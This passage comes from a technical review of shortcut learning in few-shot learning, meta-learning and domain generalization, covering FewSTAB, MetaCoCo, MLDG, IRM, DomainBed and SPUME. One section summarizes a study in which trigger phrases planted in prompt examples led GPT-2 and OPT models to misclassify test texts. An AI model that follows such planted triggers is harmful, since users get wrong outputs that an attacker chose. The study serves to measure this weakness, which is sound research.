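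The paper also covers three newer methods, UniSiam, PsCo and BECLR, which lost between 16 and 18 points on miniImageNet with five support images. Interventional few-shot learning (IFSL), a 2020 remedy that uses causal reasoning to correct for misleading context, did little. When Zheng and colleagues added it to four methods, FewSTAB scores changed by −0.1 to +3.2 points with five support images, and two of the four methods scored worse with one support image.

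### MetaCoCo: photographs sorted by context

FewSTAB finds its shortcuts in existing datasets, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) built a new dataset, *MetaCoCo*, to study them. They searched the web for combinations such as "dog on grass", and two annotators checked each image, which took about 2,500 hours in total. The dataset has 175,637 images of 100 classes in 155 contexts, which can be places, activities, colors or materials. The 64 classes with the most images are for training, 16 are for validation and 20 are for testing.

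Because every image has a context label, an episode's support and query sets can use the same contexts or different ones. Zhang and colleagues found that learners did better when the contexts matched, which agrees with the FewSTAB results.

Their main results are accuracies averaged over all five classes, so guessing would score 20%:

| Method | One support image per class | Five support images per class |
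|---|---|---|
| ANIL | 36.6% | 50.5% |
| MAML | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| ProtoNet | 42.7% | 59.5% |
| RFS | 47.0% | 56.7% |
| CAN | 48.9% | 62.4% |
| PUTM | 60.2% | 72.4% |

PUTM, the best of the methods they tested, uses all the unlabeled queries of an episode together. Larger networks did not solve the problem. ProtoNet's accuracy with five support images rose from 51.4% with a very small network to 59.5% with a 12-layer one, then fell to 57.8% with 18 layers. IFSL again made almost no difference, changing the five-image accuracies of four methods by between −0.3 and +1.0 points.

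These accuracies are lower than on earlier few-shot datasets, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that spurious correlations are to blame. ProtoNet, for example, averaged 74.5% on miniImageNet in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. But MetaCoCo and miniImageNet differ in much more than their shortcuts. MetaCoCo's training classes include many animals and vehicles, often labeled by surroundings such as grass, water or snow, while its test classes include sweaters, forks and curtains, whose contexts are mostly colors and materials. A learner could struggle with that change even if it had never relied on a background. The comparison between matching and different contexts is better evidence because both kinds of episode use the same dataset.

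### Features carried over from other tasks

In FewSTAB, the shortcut comes from the support set. *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a learner can also pick up a shortcut from other training tasks. For example, color helps distinguish lemons from limes but not vans from trucks. A network trained on both tasks learns to detect color, which may then influence how it classifies vehicles.

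Wang and colleagues draw a causal diagram of two tasks, $i$ and $j$. Arrows run from the label $Y_i$ to the features that matter only in task $i$, called $A^i$, and to the features that matter in both tasks, called $B^{i,j}$. Arrows then run from both sets of features to the image $X_i$. Task $j$ has the same structure, and nothing connects $A^j$ with $Y_i$. A classifier works in the opposite direction, from the image through the features to the label. Wang and colleagues argue that learning both tasks together creates two false paths, from $A^j$ to $Y_i$ and from $A^i$ to $Y_j$, which they call task confounders.

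They support this with a theorem about two binary tasks that have no features in common. The best classifier for each task still gives some weight to the other task's features if the two labels are related, and with limited data it does so even if they are unrelated. The theorem defines related labels as having a correlation other than 0.5, which makes sense if "correlation" means the probability that the labels agree. The theorem applies only loosely to episodes, because it assumes that every example has a label for both tasks, while an image in an ordinary episode has a label for only one.

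To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues take a partly trained MAML model and adapt it to task $j$ in two ways, once directly and once after a detour through task $i$. They then divide the losses on the query set of task $j$:

$$R_{i,j}=\frac{\mathcal L_j(\text{adapt to } i,\text{ then to } j)}{\mathcal L_j(\text{adapt to } j\text{ only})}$$

The experiment used 300 training tasks and 100 test tasks from miniImageNet. A ratio above 1 means that task $i$ made the model worse at task $j$. These harmful pairs became rarer as training went on but never disappeared.

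That shows interference between tasks, but not that misplaced features cause it. Classes in an episode are normally numbered arbitrarily. If class 1 was "lemon" in task $i$ and is "van" in task $j$, the detour has already trained the first output to respond to lemons, and the model must undo this before it can learn about vans. The arbitrary numbering alone could therefore raise the ratio above 1.

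Their remedy, MetaCRL, can be added to existing meta-learning methods. A learned matrix converts the network's output into a set of factors, with a penalty meant to keep them from overlapping. A small second network takes the average image of a task as input and weights each factor for that task. Further penalties discourage using many factors per task or the same factors for every task. In the example, color should get a high weight for fruit and a low one for vehicles. MetaCRL learns the matrix and the weights with an inner step on the support sets and an outer step on the query sets.

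Wang and colleagues treat the support and query sets as different distributions and argue that this two-step training therefore selects causal features. But in random episodes both sets come from the same distribution, so comparing them can't reveal a shortcut. The weights may still help by suppressing features irrelevant to a task, though this is a smaller benefit than removing shortcuts.

With one support image per class, MetaCRL raised MAML's accuracy on miniImageNet from 33.2% to 41.6%, while the best competing addition raised it to 39.7%. However, the baselines were weak. ANIL scored 35.0% on this test but 51.8% in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, so the gains might be smaller with a stronger setup. On 300 tasks chosen because they suffered from interference, MetaCRL added between 3.6 and 6.2 points to four methods, while the competing additions added at most 1.1. This is the best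 evidence that MetaCRL reduces interference in particular. But none of these experiments changes a known shortcut between the support and query sets, so they don't measure the kind of robustness that FewSTAB tests.

### Language models with a shortcut in the prompt

Large language models are also in-context learners, and their support set is the labelled examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these models pick up a shortcut from those examples. The main tasks were judging whether reviews are positive or negative and whether social media posts are offensive. The researchers chose one label and added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the prompt examples with that label. They then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label, which a model that follows the trigger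 would misclassify.

The models were GPT-2, from 2019, and OPT, from 2022. The larger GPT-2 model's accuracy on one set of movie reviews fell from 63% to 12% with the trigger word. Chance is 50%, so the model wasn't just confused. It was following the trigger. Averaging the reported results for OPT over four datasets gives the following:

| OPT model size (parameters) | Accuracy without trigger | Loss with trigger word | Loss with trigger sentence |
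|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but for the trigger word this is true mainly of the largest model. For the trigger sentence, the loss is nearly the same at every size, and on product reviews the largest OPT model lost the least.

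In the controls, adding triggers only to the prompt or only to the test texts changed accuracy by a few points at most in nearly every case. The large losses appeared only when the trigger was in both places, so the models must have learned the association from the prompt. One example with a trigger among eight was enough for them to learn it. The models also used writing style as a cue when the examples with one label imitated Shakespeare or the Bible. Style is closer to a shortcut that might occur by accident.

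*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) surveys later work on the subject. GPT-2 and OPT are far weaker than the language models of 2026, so their losses don't indicate how current models would perform.

Tests of this kind are only indirect evidence about meta-training, whichever models they use. The shortcut can't be identified from the prompt, or from any single support set, so the model's choice depends on what it learned beforehand. It learned mostly from ordinary text, where nobody arranged for cues to fail between the examples and the question. If the model follows the trigger, such training doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts, but training on episodes where cues are made to fail might still prevent them. Experiments on transformers trained from scratch on such episodes test this directly.

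Success would be just as hard to interpret, because a language model that ignores the trigger may already be able to recognize a positive review with little help from the examples. To attribute the success to episodic training, a researcher would have to compare the same model with and without controlled episodic training, on tasks whose labels it could learn only from the prompt.

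## Holding out whole environments: MLDG and meta-learned invariant risk minimization

The few-shot learners in the previous section trained on episodes that drew their support and query examples from the same pool. If the training data come from several known environments, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, an episode can instead take its support set from some environments and its query set from the others. Relying on a cue that works only in the support environments then raises the query loss. The idea comes from domain generalization research, which trains a classifier on several environments so that it works in one it has never seen.

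### How MLDG works

Li, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generalize*, introduced the method, called meta-learning domain generalization (MLDG). Each training iteration has four steps:

1. Split the training environments into a support part and a query part.
2. Compute the average loss $F$ on the support environments and take a trial gradient step, $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)$.
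3. Compute the average loss $G$ of the trial weights $\theta'$ on the query environments.
4. Discard the trial weights and update the original weights $\theta$ to reduce both losses.

The objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta\; F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of the query loss. MAML has the same inner step, but it expects to take such a step again on every new task. MLDG never adapts after training. Its final weights go straight to the new environment, without any labelled examples from it, so the trial step matters only for its effect on $\theta$ during training. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Meta Adaptive Task Sampling for Few-Domain Generalization*, suspect that this is a poor use of MAML's training scheme, which was meant for fast adaptation.

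### Why MLDG rewards gradients that agree

For a small step size $\alpha$, a first-order Taylor expansion of the query loss gives

$$G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)\approx G(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla G(\theta)\cdot\nabla F(\theta)$$

and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\; F(\theta)+\beta\,G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta)$$

The first two terms are ordinary training on all the environments. The third rewards weights at which the two gradients have a large positive dot product, which means that a step that helps in the support environments also helps in the query environments. (CAML, a later method, extends this expansion.)

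A model with two weights shows what the third term does. Let the model's score be $u\,x_{\text{core}}+v\,x_{\text{shortcut}}$, where the features and the label are all $+1$ or $-1$, and let the loss be half the squared difference between score and label. The core feature matches the label 90% of the time in both environments. The shortcut matches it 90% of the time in environment A but only 30% in environment B, and the two features' errors are independent. When both weights are zero, the gradients are

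$$\nabla L_A=(-0.8,\,-0.8),\qquad \nabla L_B=(-0.8,\,+0.4)$$

The core components agree and add 0.64 to the dot product. The shortcut components have opposite signs and subtract 0.32.

Ordinary training on both environments ends with a core weight of $u=0.79$ and a small shortcut weight of $v=0.074$, since the shortcut is right 60% of the time overall. When the environments take turns as the support set and $\beta=1$, MLDG ends with $u=0.81$ and $v=0.067$ for $\alpha=0.2$, and with $u=0.86$ and $v=0.056$ for $\alpha=0.5$. The dot product term raises the core weight because a larger core weight leaves less error for the shortcut to explain, which shrinks the conflicting part of the gradients. The shortcut keeps some weight because it still lowers the average loss, and the dot product is only one of three terms in the objective.

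The reward discourages use of the shortcut here because the shortcut's direction differs between the environments. Suppose instead that the core feature matches the label 75% of the time, and the shortcut matches it 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. The starting gradients are $(-0.5,-0.8)$ and $(-0.5,-0.6)$, and the shortcut contributes 0.48 of their dot product of 0.73. Ordinary training and MLDG, at either step size, both end with $u=0.29$ and $v=0.60$.

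### The original image results

Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, a collection of 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, on three styles and tested it on the fourth. Average accuracy was 67.2% with training on the pooled images, 69.2% with the best earlier method, and 70.0% with MLDG. MLDG's largest gain over pooled training was on sketches, where accuracy rose from 53.1% to 59.0%.

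Setting $\alpha=0$, which removes the trial step, gave an accuracy of 67.9%, so the step accounted for about two of the 2.8 points gained over pooled training. This is a little surprising because $\alpha$ was only 0.0005 in the full method. A step that small would change almost nothing in the two-weight model, though the dot product may be much larger in a network with millions of weights. A variant that rewarded only the angle between the gradients, not their length, reached 68.4%. Li and colleagues did not report the variation between runs, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

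The results are now mainly of historical interest. They also show little about shortcuts, because PACS changes the style of the pictures without reversing any known cue.

### Colored MNIST and invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* built Colored MNIST from handwritten digits so that a color cue reverses between training and test. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, and a random 25% of the labels are then flipped. Each digit is colored red or green to match the resulting label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

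Because of the flipped labels, a classifier that ignores color is right at most 75% of the time, even if it reads every digit perfectly. One that uses only color is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The shortcut is therefore more accurate than the core feature during training, so a method must give up some training accuracy to succeed.

The previous section on query design described invariant risk minimization (IRM) as a search for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Formally, it is

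$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

where $\Phi$ turns an image into features, $w$ turns the features into a prediction, and $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If $\Phi$ keeps only the color, the best classifier is 90% confident in one environment and 80% confident in the other, so no single $w$ satisfies both constraints. If $\Phi$ keeps only the shape, 75% confidence is best in both. Unlike the dot product in MLDG, this criterion can reject a shortcut that always points the same way, as long as its strength varies.

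The constraints make the problem hard to solve, because each of them contains an optimization of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces them with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ makes the whole prediction, and $w$ is a number that multiplies it. The penalty is large if making all the predictions more confident or less confident would reduce the loss in some environment. IRMv1 scored 66.9% on the reversed colors, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for ERM trained on gray digits.

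### Invariant risk minimization as episodes

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, returned to the original two-level problem and used MAML to approximate it. Their method, meta-IRM, takes an inner step on one environment $e_i$ and computes the query loss on the others:

$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla R^{e_i}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\Big[\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}R^{e_j}(\theta_i')+\lambda\sigma\Big]$$

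With two training environments, this means learning from the first and testing on the second, then swapping them. The term $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the query losses, which penalizes a model that does much better in one environment than in another. The inner step takes the place of IRM's constraint by fitting the classifier to a single environment, while the outer step chooses the features. This interpretation requires the inner step to change mainly the final layer, and Bae and colleagues found that it did. However, a gradient step generally stops short of the optimum that the constraint requires.

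The table gives their accuracies on Colored MNIST, averaged over ten runs. V-REx penalizes differences in loss between environments but has no inner step.

| Method | Color matches label 90% | Color matches label 80% | Color matches label 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.6% | 79.7% | 16.4% |
| IRMv1 | 71.4% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 71.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta-IRM | 70.9% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
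| ERM on gray digits | 72.6% | 72.7% | 73.0% |

Meta-IRM was almost equally accurate in every environment. When Bae and colleagues used the same environment for the inner step and the query loss, accuracy on the reversed colors fell from 70.4% to 13.6%, so the two needed different environments.

Holding out an environment was probably not enough on its own. Suppose the inner step fits color perfectly to one environment, and the model is then tested in the other. Its query loss is 0.54 when it is overconfident and 0.36 when it is underconfident, for an average of 0.45. A model that uses only shape has a loss of 0.56 in both environments. The query loss therefore still favors color, but the difference between the two losses counts against it. Meta-IRM penalizes that difference through $\sigma$, and it also stops training once the validation losses in the training environments are nearly equal.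 Without $\sigma$, accuracy was 64.2%, perhaps because the stopping rule still favored models with similar losses across environments.

The results were closer in other tests. With half as much training data, meta-IRM scored 68.3% on the reversed colors and IRMv1 scored 58.5%. A text version used punctuation marks as the shortcut for predicting the sentiment of movie reviews. There, the two methods tied at about 62% with noisy labels, while without the noise meta-IRM scored 73.0% and IRMv1 scored 67.4%.

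Bae and colleagues also added a second shortcut to Colored MNIST, a small patch of noise in one corner or another. When both shortcuts were reversed, IRMv1's accuracy fell to 13.4%, while meta-IRM scored 54.5%. Meta-IRM had avoided the shortcuts but learned little about the digits, since guessing would score 50% and it reached only 58.1% even when both shortcuts matched the label 90% of the time. Bae and colleagues nonetheless present the result as a success with slightly lower accuracy.

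### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) posed the main challenge to these methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, suspected that many published gains came from differences in networks, tuning and test procedures, so they built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets and, at first, nine algorithms. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

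By then, the best published accuracy on PACS had risen from MLDG's 70.0% to 84.5%. An intermediate result was 75.2% for MASF, a 2019 method that combines MLDG-style episodes with penalties that cluster features by class and keep the relations between classes consistent across environments. Carefully tuned ERM with a larger network, ResNet-50, reached 85.7%, and MLDG reached 84.8% under the same conditions. The newer network and training recipe had therefore improved MLDG by almost 15 points, over five times its original advantage over pooled training.

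| Dataset | ERM | MLDG |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.6% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.1% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.8% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 68.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Average | 67.0% | 66.8% |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated that conclusion in the published 2021 version, which covers fourteen algorithms.

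The Colored MNIST figures in this table are averages over three experiments, each holding out a different environment. In the most important one, where the correlation between color and label is reversed at test time, ERM and MLDG both scored 10.0%, which is what a classifier scores by using only color. The two-weight model suggests that MLDG did no better because color correlated with the label in the same direction in both training environments, so the dot product rewarded using it.

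### How the choice of model decides the result

IRM scored 10.1% in the same experiment, far below the 66.9% in its own paper. The difference lies largely in how researchers choose among trained models. DomainBed compares three rules, and they give very different accuracies on the reversed colors:

| Images used to choose the model | ERM | MLDG | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
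| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Images from the test environment | 30.0% | 30.4% | 65.2% |

On held-out images from the training environments, a model that uses color is right about 85% of the time and a model that ignores it at most 75%. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on these images therefore discards the robust model, even if training has produced one. Holding out one of the two training environments for validation doesn't help, since color predicts the label well in both.

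The third rule finds the robust model but uses labelled images with reversed colors, which nobody would have in a real deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not count it as a valid benchmark, but it helps show whether a method failed to produce a robust model or the other rules failed to select one. Some of the 20 IRM settings produced a mostly color-blind classifier that the other rules missed, whereas MLDG didn't produce one at any setting. Averaged over all seven datasets, MLDG scored 69.1% under this rule and ERM scored 68.9%.

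Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the model. Meta-IRM has at least part of one, because its stopping rule is based on equal losses and uses only the training environments.

### Replies and later tests

One reply is that most of DomainBed doesn't test robustness to shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) observe that on many benchmarks, models that do better in the training environments also do better in new ones, whereas harmful shortcuts should produce the opposite pattern. They conclude that these benchmarks lack the shifts that make shortcuts harmful, and that ERM does well on them for this reason. On this view, ERM's tie with MLDG on PACS is weak evidence about either method's use of shortcuts. This objection doesn't apply to their tie at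 10.0% on Colored MNIST, where relying on color severely hurts accuracy in the new environment.

Averages can also hide such shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of common benchmarks for coherent subsets where the usual pattern reverses and models with higher accuracy in the training environments do worse. They found such subsets, some covering more than half of the test set. So ERM's average accuracy may hide failures even on ordinary photographs, although this doesn't show that MLDG or IRM would avoid them.

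*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out a separate problem with pretrained networks. The usual definition of the task ignores pretraining, which can leak information about the supposedly unseen environment. For example, a network pretrained on a huge collection of photographs has an obvious head start on the photographs in PACS.

In recent experiments, some newer methods beat ERM, but the older ones have not regained their advantage. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) froze the pretrained network so that any difference in accuracy would come from the training objective. ERM and IRM tied at 62.2% on PACS and were within half a point of each other on VLCS and Office-Home, while the paper's own method gained two to four points. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM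 scored 81.1% on PACS, ERM 83.8%, and the best newer method 87.3%.

Recent tables provide less new evidence about MLDG than their number suggests, because some reuse earlier results. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, lists MLDG at 84.9% and ERM at 85.5% on PACS, but takes both figures from DomainBed.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares IRM and ERM on a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training examples, IRM scored 72.0% in the new environment and ERM scored 69.0%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91.0% and 90.0%. This version must be much easier than the original, where no classifier that ignores color can exceed 75%, so the narrow gap doesn't contradict the earlier results.

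### Shifts that the training environments do not contain

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) examined the sources of error on Colored MNIST. Most of the algorithms it tested learned features that behaved the same way across the training environments but not in the test environment. A method can therefore meet its own criterion during training and still fail on a new shift.

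*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows that performance depends heavily on which environments are available. Its experiments each added one environment to Colored MNIST. When color matched the label 70% of the time in the new environment, the methods still did far worse on the reversed colors than elsewhere. When color matched the label only 20% of the time, so that the new environment also reversed the correlation, most of that gap disappeared.

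DomainBed's other two Colored MNIST experiments show the same thing for ordinary training. Both include the environment with reversed colors among the two used for training. ERM scores 72.7% and 73.2% on the environment left out, close to the ceiling of 75%, and MLDG scores 71.4% and 73.3%. In the second case, color matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other. When the two are pooled in equal parts, color has no relation to the label, so it doesn't help ERM predict the label and MLDG's episodes have nothing left to correct.

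## SPUME: episodes built from detected image attributes

MLDG and meta-IRM can only compare environments that someone has already separated. Most datasets are a single set of labelled images, with no record of which ones break a shortcut. Zheng and colleagues designed SPUME (spuriousness-aware meta-learning) to build shortcut-breaking episodes from such datasets. It uses image captions to identify possible shortcuts, much as their FewSTAB test does, but for training instead of testing.

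### From captions to episodes

As in FewSTAB, the attributes are the nouns and adjectives in the captions. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Score each pair of a class and an attribute by how strongly the classifier's accuracy on that class depends on the attribute.
2. Draw two attributes for each class, favoring those with high scores.
3. Fill the class's part of the support set with images that have the first attribute, and its part of the query set with images that have the second.
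4. Average the support images of each class and assign every query to the most similar average.
5. Adjust the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns images into vectors, to reduce the loss on the queries.

In the paper's example for landbirds, the attributes are "horse" for the support set and "ocean" for the query set. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds are all forest, so "horse" is probably a captioning mistake. The mistake need not matter if the captioning model tends to output "horse" for a certain kind of greenery, because the word then still selects landbirds on land, while "ocean" selects landbirds on water.

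The score for class $y$ and attribute $a$ is

$$\gamma(y,a)=\tanh\left|\log\frac{\text{accuracy on class } y \text{ with } a}{\text{accuracy on class } y \text{ without } a}\right|$$

Suppose the classifier recognizes 60% of landbirds whose captions mention an ocean and 95% of the other landbirds. The ratio of the two accuracies is 0.632, its natural logarithm is −0.459, and the score is $\tanh(0.459)=0.43$. If the accuracies were 90% and 95%, the score would be 0.05. The score is zero when the accuracies are equal and approaches 1 as one of them approaches zero.

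Because of the absolute value, an attribute can score highly by either helping or hurting the classifier. Water helps a background-reliant classifier recognize waterbirds but hurts it on landbirds, and SPUME needs both kinds of images to build a contrast.

But an attribute can score highly without being a shortcut. If "blurry" birds are hard to recognize, "blurry" scores highly whether or not the classifier uses blur as a cue. A core feature can score highly too, since waterbirds with "duck" in the caption may be easier to classify. And an attribute that appears in only two images gets the maximum score if the classifier misclassifies both. The score also depends on the classifier making some mistakes. On images it has memorized, accuracy is near 100% with or without the attribute, so every score is near zero.

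### What an episode teaches

SPUME compares a query with the class averages by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In the two-number example from the first section, $a$ is the weight on the bird and $b$ the weight on the background. Take an episode in which the support landbirds are on land and the support waterbirds are on water. A landbird on the ocean then has these similarities:

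$$\cos(\text{query},\text{landbird average})=\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2},\qquad \cos(\text{query},\text{waterbird average})=\frac{b^2-a^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=2$, they are −0.6 and 0.6, so the classifier labels it a waterbird. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, they are 0.6 and −0.6, and the classifier is right. Doubling both weights doesn't change these values, because they depend only on the ratio of $a$ to $b$. A network therefore can't lower its loss by lengthening all its vectors, and has to reduce the background's share.

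SPUME draws each class's attributes separately, so not every episode is this demanding. Suppose landbirds get "ocean" in the support set and "horse" in the query set, while waterbirds are on water in both. The background then doesn't distinguish the two classes in the support set, and the classifier gets the landbird queries right for any positive $a$. If landbirds get "horse" and "tree" instead, the background is the same in both sets. If both classes change backgrounds, the episode follows design C, but a classifier that uses class averages can't learn to reverse the shortcut.

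Drawing attributes instead of images also changes how often rare images appear. Only 5% of the landbirds in the Waterbirds training set are on water. If one in five of the attributes found for landbirds described water, and SPUME drew them with equal probability, landbirds on water would fill about one set in five, and about a third of the pairs would contrast water with land. So SPUME both separates the support and query sets by attribute and shows the network the minority groups much more often.

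### Results

Zheng and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 85.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 66.4% for ERM, and 86.0% on CelebA, compared with 45.7% for ERM. These results are within about four points on Waterbirds and three on CelebA of the figures that *SAGE* (2026) lists for GroupDRO, which needs group labels.

SPUME was also tested on datasets not built around a single planted shortcut. NICO contains photographs sorted by context, and its test images show the same classes in contexts that were rare or missing in training. For ImageNet-A, the classifier trains on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes of ordinary photographs, and is tested on photographs selected because standard classifiers get them wrong. SPUME had the best results of the compared methods on both. This is useful evidence because the training episodes were not built around a shortcut known to be in the test.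 However, accuracy on ImageNet-A can rise for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and the dataset has no groups that would show which cue a classifier stopped using.

The Waterbirds baseline also varies between papers. *NeuronTune*, a 2025 paper by the same three researchers, reports that ERM scores 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. SPUME's 19.5-point advantage on Waterbirds would be six points smaller against that baseline.

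### Where the gain comes from

An ablation removes parts of a method to see what each one contributes. The Waterbirds results, arranged from the simplest version to the full method, are as follows:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4% | |
| ERM with a cosine classifier | 75.5% | +9.1 points |
| Random episodes | 78.7% | +3.2 points |
| Attribute episodes, all attributes scored equally | 85.1% | +6.4 points |
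| Attribute episodes with spuriousness scores | 85.7–85.9% | +0.6 to 0.8 points |

Almost half of the total gain comes from the cosine classifier, which doesn't depend on captions or episodes. This is possibly because cosine scores are bounded. An ordinary network can make its predictions on the majority groups more and more confident by lengthening its vectors, which a cosine classifier prevents. GroupDRO needed a strong penalty on large weights to work reliably, and the cosine may have a similar effect. The ablation doesn't test this explanation.

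Random episodes add another three points, even though their support and query sets come from the same pool. Class balance is a plausible reason, since waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set but episodes usually contain equal numbers of each class. *NeuronTune* provides some evidence of how much balance can matter. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) retrained only the last layer of an ERM network on class-balanced data, without addressing shortcuts. This raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by ten points on Waterbirds, to 82.7%, and by about seven points on CelebA, to 53.9%, so balancing the classes is far from enough on CelebA.

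The attribute episodes add about seven points over random ones. This gain supports designing episodes around shortcuts, but it doesn't establish that the contrast between support and query sets is responsible. Attribute episodes also contain more minority images, which could improve worst-group accuracy even if both sets had the same attributes. Drawing images as SPUME does, then shuffling them between the two sets, would distinguish between these explanations.

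The spuriousness scores contribute little. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, with 642 test images, then 0.8 points is about five images. The score was supposed to focus the episodes on the shortcuts the classifier actually uses, so its small effect is a little disappointing, but it also means the method doesn't depend on getting the score right. Contrasting almost any pair of attributes seems to be enough on Waterbirds, where much of what a caption can mention besides the bird is the background.

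### Choosing the final model

SPUME also uses the detected attributes to choose among the models saved during training. It splits the validation images by class and detected attribute, computes the accuracy on each subset, and averages these accuracies with equal weight. Zheng and colleagues call this average pseudo-unbiased accuracy, and their released code reports its final score from the model with the highest average.

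The rule gives more weight to rare combinations. If the validation set has the same mixture as the training set, a classifier that relies entirely on background gets 95% of landbirds right. But if one in five landbird attributes describes water and the captions are accurate, its pseudo-unbiased accuracy on landbirds is only 80%, so it now scores below a classifier that gets 90% right on either background.

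The competing methods without group labels didn't have this rule, so the comparison with them reflects both better training and better selection. The DomainBed results for IRM showed how large the effect of selection can be. Selection probably matters less on Waterbirds, because the validation set already splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so a classifier that relies on background gets an average accuracy of only 50%. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way, which makes average accuracy nearly useless for selection. Blond men are 0.9% of the training images, and in a validation set with the same mixture, a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point.

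### CelebA correlations that grew stronger

Zheng and colleagues compared spuriousness scores before and after training. On CelebA, some class-attribute pairs had higher scores afterwards, although worst-group accuracy had risen by 40 points.

A higher score doesn't always mean heavier reliance on the attribute. For example, accuracy on a class might be 98% with some attribute and 95% without it before training, and 92% and 84% afterwards. The score triples, from 0.03 to 0.09, but this may be because the new classifier no longer uses gender, which makes the images without the attribute harder to classify.

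The classifier may only have replaced one shortcut with another. CelebA photographs differ in hats, lighting, make-up and backdrop as well as gender, and an episode that contrasts two of these attributes leaves the others as useful to the classifier as before. Worst-group accuracy can't show whether this happened, because the CelebA groups cover only gender and hair color.

### What the captions miss

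SPUME never builds an episode from an attribute that no caption mentions. It will therefore usually reward a model for using a camera's color cast or a faint texture, like the watermark discussed earlier, unless that cue correlates with something the captions mention.

Captioning models also miss plenty of ordinary objects. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a tool that searches for unexpected associations in vision-language models, includes an argument that such errors do limited damage. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a caption mentions an attribute when it is present, and $\beta$ the probability when it is absent. If the attribute is present in a share $\pi$ of some images, the captions mention it in a share $\beta+(\alpha-\beta)\pi$. Comparing two sets of images gives

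$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

The observed difference therefore has the right sign whenever detection is better than chance ($\alpha>\beta$), assuming the error rates are the same in both sets. A captioning model that is more likely to write "water" because the image shows a duck would break this assumption.

For SPUME, though, the size of a score matters as well as its direction, and missed mentions can make it much smaller. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water. Suppose the captioning model has $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.05$, and the classifier recognizes 95% of waterbirds on water and 40% of those on land. The true score for water is then 0.70, but the score computed from the captions is 0.06, because 89% of the waterbirds whose captions don't mention water are in fact on water. With errors like these, the most important shortcut could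 have a lower score than some rare word. This may be one reason the scores add so little to SPUME.

These errors harm the episodes less. With the same error rates, 39% of the waterbirds whose captions mention land are actually on land, compared with 5% of all waterbirds. Selecting by caption is a poor filter, but it makes the useful examples almost eight times as common.

### Finding the exceptions without captions

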